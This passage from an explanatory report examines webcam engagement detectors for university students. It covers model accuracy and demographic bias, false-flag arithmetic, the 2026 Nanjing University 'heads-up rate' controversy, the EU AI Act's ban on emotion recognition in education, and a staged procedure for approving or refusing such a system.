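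Video and better questions help. In *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis*, the open model InternVL2 answered 15 yes-or-no questions about gaze, face, posture and distractions. It reached 45% to 51% accuracy on EngageNet's four levels, depending on the settings, while a model trained on the dataset reached 69%. On a smaller set of clips of students watching an online lecture, labelled as focused or not, InternVL2 reached 71% and the trained model 75%. It is hard to say how much better than guessing these scores are without knowing the share of focused clips.

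Ten experienced annotators who rated 50 EngageNet clips matched the official label only 46% of the time, though they came within one level 89% of the time. A trained model can therefore reproduce these labels better than people can, perhaps because it has learned the original annotators' habits. The study also chose reliable clips for training by checking whether InternVL2 agreed with their labels. People matched the labels on 42% of the clips that passed this filter and 50.5% of those that failed, so the filter didn't select labels that people were more likely to agree with. If InternVL2 misreads older faces, the same filter would mark correct labels for older students as doubtful.

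Classroom actions are also difficult for models to recognize without local training. *Context Matters* (2026) reports a best result of 52.1% on 46 clips without such training and mentions confusion between reading and writing.

Pretrained models currently seem more useful as one input to a locally trained system. *Semantic-Enhanced Sparse Temporal Modeling for Dynamic Engagement Estimation in Multimodal Interactions* (Yu, Ghazali and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won MultiMediate in 2026. The team fed video, sound and transcripts to Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns them into lists of numbers, and trained a network to predict engagement. With the Gemini numbers alone, concordance on validation data was 0.65 for the European recordings and 0.55 for the Japanese ones. With all the features, it was 0.86 and 0.74. Leaving out only the Gemini numbers lowered these scores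 by about 0.01. On the test sessions, Funk and colleagues report that the full system scored 0.80 on the European recordings and 0.59 on the Japanese ones, so even a locally trained system did much worse on the Japanese recordings.

### Bias in pretrained models

A model trained on billions of web images is trained on far more kinds of people than one trained on 40 students, but also on the way the web portrays them. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), an audit of a large public collection of web images, found men over-represented among angry faces and women among happy ones, as in AffectNet, though the associations were weak overall. CLIP and ViT had the largest average gender bias scores of the seven expression models that Hosseini and colleagues tested, but those averages include the doubtful measures discussed earlier.

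Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, asked vision-language models questions about hiring, law and health that a photograph of a face can't answer. Models routinely inferred qualifications, illness or threat instead of declining, and the weakest did so on 99% of such questions. A model could make the same mistake with a blank face in a lecture. Sound may be riskier than video. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models that handle text, images, audio and video, on tasks that didn't include emotion. Differences between groups were fairly small on images and video, but audio showed large differences by age, gender and language.

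These studies don't measure engagement, and Goyal and colleagues don't break down their errors by demographic group. The university would have to do that itself. Prompting a model needs no training data, so the university can test on nearly all its labelled students, which helps when it has only 40. It should choose the wording of the prompt on a few of them and test on the rest, because choosing the prompt with the best test score inflates the result, just as choosing a checkpoint that way does. It should also repeat each question, because GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs for only 68% of frames.

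*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) suggests another check. The researchers changed only the gender in written descriptions of people to see whether a model's guess about the emotion changed too. The university could do this with descriptions of students in a lecture. It would need to rerun all these tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

### Claiming less

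The university can also leave the model as it is and publish it only for the population it has tested. The claim might read: "Flags disengagement, as judged by observers, in students aged 18 to 25 at this university who watch recorded lectures alone on a laptop." The university should publish the claim with the number of test students, the error rates and their uncertainty intervals, and a list of the groups with too few students to support any statement.

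Describing a model more narrowly takes almost no effort and can be more accurate than the titles of some published work. The DAPA paper and Zhang and colleagues' paper both have "generalizable" in their titles. DAPA could be described more narrowly as predicting engagement in new sessions when the collection they come from already has labelled sessions.

Written limits are easy to ignore, and other researchers have already described DAiSEE as demographically balanced. The university should build the limits into the software, so that the detector stays off in live lessons and for students outside the tested ages. With the present recruits, that excludes the 45% of online students who are 26 or older. Those students would lose any benefit from the hints, so the university should offer everyone a camera-free alternative, such as a button that slows the lecture down. It can then recruit students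 aged 26 to 40, the largest group it has left out, and extend the claim to them if the detector passes.

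## Deciding whether the system may be used

Even if the webcam detector passes its tests for students under 26 who watch recorded lectures alone, whether the university may use it depends on who sees the flags, what they do with them and where the university is. In the European Union, using it in teaching is probably illegal.

### From a wrong score to a harm

A student takes notes on paper during a recorded lecture, and the detector flags her because she is looking down. If the software only offers to replay the last minute, she loses a few seconds. Suppose instead that her lecturer gets a weekly list of flagged students. The lecturer has 200 students and no time to watch clips, so he sends her a warning or lowers her participation mark. She can't easily contest it, because the list doesn't show what she was doing. She stops taking notes and looks at the screen, and the flags stop. The lecturer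 concludes that his response worked, although she may now be learning less.

How often this happens depends heavily on how many students are disengaged. Take a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, and 1,000 students with one clip each:

| Disengaged students | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (30%) | 240 | 70 | 77% |
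| 50 (5%) | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Where 5% of students are disengaged, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.2% for 77% of flags to still be correct. If a detector helps students stay engaged, a smaller share of its flags will be correct, because fewer students will be disengaged.

False flags add up over a lecture. Fifty minutes contain 300 ten-second clips, so if the detector wrongly flags 10% of attentive clips, a student who follows throughout gets about 30 flags. If it misclassifies her resting face in 40% of clips, she gets 120. At the detector's usual error rates, a student who is disengaged for a fifth of the lecture gets 0.80 × 60 + 0.10 × 240 = 72, so a lecturer who ranks students by flags would warn the attentive student first.

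The detector's mistakes can then enter the training data. Suppose lecturers in the 5% case confirm all 135 flags without checking and assume that everyone else was engaged. The new dataset labels 135 students as disengaged instead of 50, and a test on these data would give the detector perfect recall and precision because its output matches every label. Lecturers who check each flag would remove the 95 false ones, but they would still miss the ten disengaged students whom the detector never flagged.

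### The dispute at Nanjing University

In autumn 2026, Nanjing University told students that it would use a "smart classroom" system, upgraded over the summer, to record attendance in certain courses for a week. *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* (王, 2026) reports that the contract was worth about 31.5 million yuan and covered 113 classrooms on one campus. The tender specified face detection, face recognition, automatic headcounts and a "heads-up rate", the share of students with their heads raised. One teacher told a class that the attendance data would directly affect their marks and could even lose them their exam result.

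A screenshot then spread online. According to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), it showed a lecture hall with 159 students expected, 95 present and 70 late, and a heads-up rate of 92.63%. That is 88 of the 95 present. Many had computers in front of them, and you can't tell from the rate which of them were taking notes.

Some students told reporters that nobody had asked for their consent, and that they worried about the university and a technology company holding their facial data. They also disliked having their heads counted, even if the system didn't identify them. 沈 (2026), in *一流学府何必强求抬头率？*, objected that the position of a student's head doesn't prove whether they are attentive or distracted. 沈 also argued that students who sat up straight to earn marks would abandon the sincerity that study requires.

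On 4 November, the university denied that attendance would count towards marks and described the headcount as a pilot to support teaching reform. It attributed the screenshot to an online inspection at its Suzhou campus in May, not to the new system. It said the system no longer calculated heads-up rates because students now learn in more varied ways in class. This reason resembles the problem with head position described earlier.

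The university said that its system does not collect biometric data or recognise faces in teaching "without authorisation". As 王 reports it, the statement doesn't specify who could give that authorisation. Students therefore have an assurance about current practice, but the system may still be able to do what the tender requested.

财新网's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026) reports that Nanjing is one of several Chinese universities with such systems, and that some officials counted raised heads before they had cameras to do it. According to 中国新闻周刊's *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026), attendance and heads-up rates make up 30% of the general teaching-quality rating at Wuhan University's School of Urban Design. Teachers who finish in the university's bottom ten twice in a row cannot lead a course the following term.

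### Who bears the errors

The tests described earlier suggest that older students with neutral faces, students who write on paper, and perhaps students whose head coverings or illnesses make their expressions harder to read would get more than their share of false flags. Measuring the heads-up rate can also harm teachers. One told 中国新闻周刊 that her students look up only when she talks about friendship and dating, and look down again when she turns to theory, so the measure would give her a reason to teach less theory.

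Some of this harm is documented. Models make more errors for some groups, students in China have complained of feeling watched, and universities have attached consequences to crude measures of attendance and attention. One teacher recalled that a lecturer lost performance pay after only three of 40 students came to class on a snowy day. In the Wuhan and Henan inspections that the magazine describes, people did the counting rather than software, so these cases show how managers use such numbers, not what automated errors have caused.

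Other harms are predictions. Neither 王 nor 中国新闻周刊 reports a student who lost marks because software misjudged their attention. 沈 and Ye Kefei, a blogger translated by China Digital Times, expect students to pose for the camera, but neither describes a case. The prediction is plausible because sitting up straight is much easier for a student than accepting a lower mark. Retraining on confirmed flags is also a hypothetical risk here, which a university can prevent by keeping those flags out of the training data.

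### Help for teachers

Supporters of classroom sensing are responding to real problems. A philosophy teacher told 中国新闻周刊 that an electronic sign-in had shown three students missing from his class, while an inspector's roll-call found ten. The inspector wanted him to check attendance three times per class, which would take up a lot of teaching time with 50 to 100 students. An automatic headcount could help, but the need for one doesn't justify an engagement detector, because counting students requires no judgement about what they are thinking.

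The case for engagement sensing is stronger when no teacher is present, as with a recorded lecture. Supporters can also fairly point out that teachers misread faces, and that usually no one measures their errors. But a teacher knows whether the class is supposed to be writing and can check with a student who looks lost.

Some universities limit what the data can affect. An associate professor at a university in Shaanxi said it has cameras in all its multimedia classrooms but doesn't use the resulting rates in decisions about marks, pay or promotion. This policy prevents much of the damage while it lasts. The philosophy teacher thought monitoring had some effect on discipline, but worried that outside rewards and punishments make it harder for students to develop their own reasons to study. His system can flag someone playing a phone game, but a teacher still has to check, and it can't tell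 whether a student with a laptop is taking notes.

### Objections that an audit can't answer

Some critics think engagement can't be inferred from faces and posture. If they are right, equal error rates only show that the detector reproduces its labels equally badly for everyone. The university could try to answer this objection for a narrow use, for example by testing whether the detector's flags predict which parts of a new lecture students fail to understand. The results reported so far for individual students are much too weak to justify using the system for marks or discipline.

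Others object to the monitoring even if it is accurate. Ye calls a university a place for "trust-based, non-coercive intellectual exchange between adults". On this view, greater accuracy makes the monitoring worse, because it reveals more about students without their consent. Another blogger translated by China Digital Times takes a milder position and objects mainly to universities imposing the system without consulting staff and students or getting their consent.

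Students' consent is hard to rely on when the university asking for it also awards their degrees. Their consent means more if the detector runs on their own laptops, sends nothing to the university and can be switched off without penalty. These conditions also remove much of the objection to surveillance, which applies in full to a system that reports named students to their lecturer, though a student may still reasonably dislike the detector.

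### What EU law bans

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Amendments adopted in July 2026 added other prohibitions but did not change this one.

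The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* sets out the reasons that the Act and the European Commission's guidelines give for banning emotion recognition in workplaces and education. Lawmakers doubted that the technology is reliable or works across populations, and they thought workers and students were in a weak position to resist it. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and movements. The guidelines apply it to every level of education, and the Dutch data protection authority says this includes distance learning.

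The Act's list of example emotions doesn't include engagement, but the list isn't exhaustive. The guidelines treat attitudes as emotions so that suppliers can't escape the ban by renaming what they measure. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explicitly gives an AI system that monitors the attention of students or teachers as an example of a banned practice. An EU university should therefore assume that it may not use the webcam detector in its courses. Leaving out students' names probably wouldn't help, because under the definition the guidelines use, biometric data doesn't have to identify anyone.

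The following distinctions come from the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU adult-learning site EPALE and the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*.

| Use | Probable status under the ban |
|---|---|
| Inferring boredom or attention from students' faces | Banned |
| Detecting emotion in applicants during admissions | Banned |
| Tracking eyes in an online exam to detect forbidden notes | Allowed by this article if the system infers no emotion |
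| Inferring emotion from written text | Outside the ban |
| Detecting fatigue in drivers or pilots to prevent accidents | Outside the ban |
| Monitoring staff for stress or burnout as a well-being measure | Not covered by the medical exception |
| Inferring customers' emotions in a shop | Outside the ban, but high-risk |

A heads-up rate is harder to classify. Detecting an obvious movement is not emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion, and the Future of Privacy Forum reads the Act's definition as covering individuals rather than groups. But a university that calls the rate a measure of attention weakens its argument that the rate is not emotion recognition, especially given the German regulator's example.

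Lawyers also disagree about software that infers intentions, such as an intention to cheat. *Teaching without emotions* argues that the ban's wording covers intentions as well as emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum correctly points out that the ban mentions only emotions, while intentions appear in the Act's separate definition of emotion recognition systems. The Dutch authority, however, reads the ban more broadly. The Commission's guidelines don't bind courts, so such questions will remain open until judges decide them.

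The guidelines limit the therapeutic exception to certified medical devices and the safety exception to protecting life and health, which excludes preventing fraud or protecting property. Organisations may not reuse data from these uses for other purposes. The Act doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so researchers can still film volunteers and test models on them, subject to data protection law.

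Data protection law alone can restrict emotion recognition. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the law by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. It ordered the bank to stop this analysis.

### Duties for systems the EU permits

Emotion recognition that falls outside the ban counts as high-risk. So do some educational systems that use no biometric data, such as software that evaluates what students have learned. A detector based on students' answers and hint requests could also count as high-risk if it steers their learning. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the rules for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 as first planned. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were missing, and by October 2026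 only one, on quality management, had appeared.

Once the rules apply, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* will require developers to follow practices covering design choices, data collection, and the data's origin and original purpose. The data must also be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and must reflect the places and settings where people will use it. The Act sets no minimum number of people or institutions, but a supplier would struggle to defend 40 computing students from one campus as training data for a system sold to schools across Europe.

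Checking for bias may require data that EU law treats as especially sensitive, including ethnicity and health, though age and sex are ordinary personal data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act. This article lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed the data, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

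The university couldn't rely on Article 4a to publish participants' ethnicity alongside their clips or to give that data to an outside auditor. If it deletes the data after correcting a bias, it may have to ask participants again for the next check. Instead of relying on Article 4a, it could seek explicit consent under general data protection law, but students must then be free to decline. Article 4a also doesn't make a banned detector legal or create a duty to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

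### Rules elsewhere

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, treats biometric data as sensitive. Organisations that process it must have a specific purpose, a sufficient need and usually separate consent. These conditions may not apply to a heads-up rate that identifies nobody, so a university that promises not to recognise faces still has to decide whether it should count raised heads.

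The United States has no federal ban like the EU's. Illinois requires private organisations to get written consent before collecting scans of face geometry, but exempts many financial institutions. Federal judges have dismissed claims against universities over exam software because the universities lend to students and so qualify for that exemption. Britain has no specific ban either, but general data protection law applies, and the UK Information Commissioner's Office warned organisations in 2022 about the risks of emotion analysis. A university outside the EU may therefore be legally free to use a detector that would be illegal in France, and has to decide for itself whether to use it.

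### A procedure that can end in refusal

The Commission's updated advice for teachers includes questions on human oversight, fairness and privacy, as Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* reports. Questions are more useful when a bad answer stops the project. The university could take these in order and refuse the system at the first one it fails:

1. What will someone do differently because of a flag? If nobody can answer, there is no reason to collect the data.
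2. Is this use legal for these students, in this country and with this kind of data?
3. Would something less intrusive work? A short quiz question or a button that slows the lecture down may be enough.
4. Can students refuse without losing marks, help or access to the course?
5. Do the labels hold for these students, and has the detector met limits set in advance for the worst-served group, on unseen students and unseen lectures?
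6. Do the correct flags do more good than the false ones do harm?
7. In a randomised trial, do students who get the hints learn more than students who don't?

The answer to the sixth question depends on the action a flag triggers as well as on the detector. When 5% of students are disengaged, the detector in the earlier example produces 95 false flags for every 40 correct ones. A correct flag must therefore do at least 95 / 40 = 2.4 times as much good as a false one does harm. An offer to replay the last minute might meet that condition, since a student can ignore it. A formal warning almost certainly wouldn't. When 30% of students are disengaged, there are 70 false flags for every 240 correct ones and the required ratio falls to 0.29, but a warning would still reach 70 students who had done nothing wrong.

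The trial should measure learning with a quiz or exam. If it counted the system's flags instead, it would appear to succeed even if students had only learned to face the camera.

Whoever bought or built the system should not decide whether it may be used. After spending 31.5 million yuan, a university will find it hard to conclude that it doesn't need the software, so it should answer at least the first four questions before it issues a tender. If it refuses the system, it should publish the refusal with its reasons, and reconsider only if the law, the evidence or the proposed use changes.

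### After release

If the university goes ahead, it needs to check students the detector doesn't flag as well as those it does. In the 5% example, only ten of the 865 unflagged students are disengaged, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one, and reviewing enough clips would take a lot of work. It would take less work to ask all participating students occasional questions, at random moments, about the last few minutes of the lecture and compare their answers with the flags. A wrong answer doesn't prove disengagement, but a detector whose flags don't predict wrong answers at all probably isn't helping.

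The university can compare flag rates between groups every week because doing so requires no new labels. A change in the rate is a reason to investigate but doesn't identify the cause. The example detector should flag 13.5% of students when 5% are disengaged. If it starts flagging 20%, disengagement may have risen to 14%, or the false-positive rate may have risen from 10% to 17%. Someone has to review a sample of clips to find out which.

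The university should rerun its tests after each model update and whenever the lectures or the mix of students change. It should keep a set of recordings made before release by students who had no reason to pose for the detector. Students also need a way to challenge a flag and have a person look at the clip. The university should record how many flags it overturns for each group, bearing in mind that some students will be less willing to complain.

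Before release, the university should decide what would make it switch the detector off, such as fewer than half of the reviewed flags being right, and name the person who will do it. It should treat any request to use the flags for marks, discipline or staff appraisal as a new proposal and start again from the first question. Written limits on use have to reach every teacher who can see the data, as the confusion over marks at Nanjing shows. Permission to run the detector should expire after a year unless the university repeats the tests and renews it.
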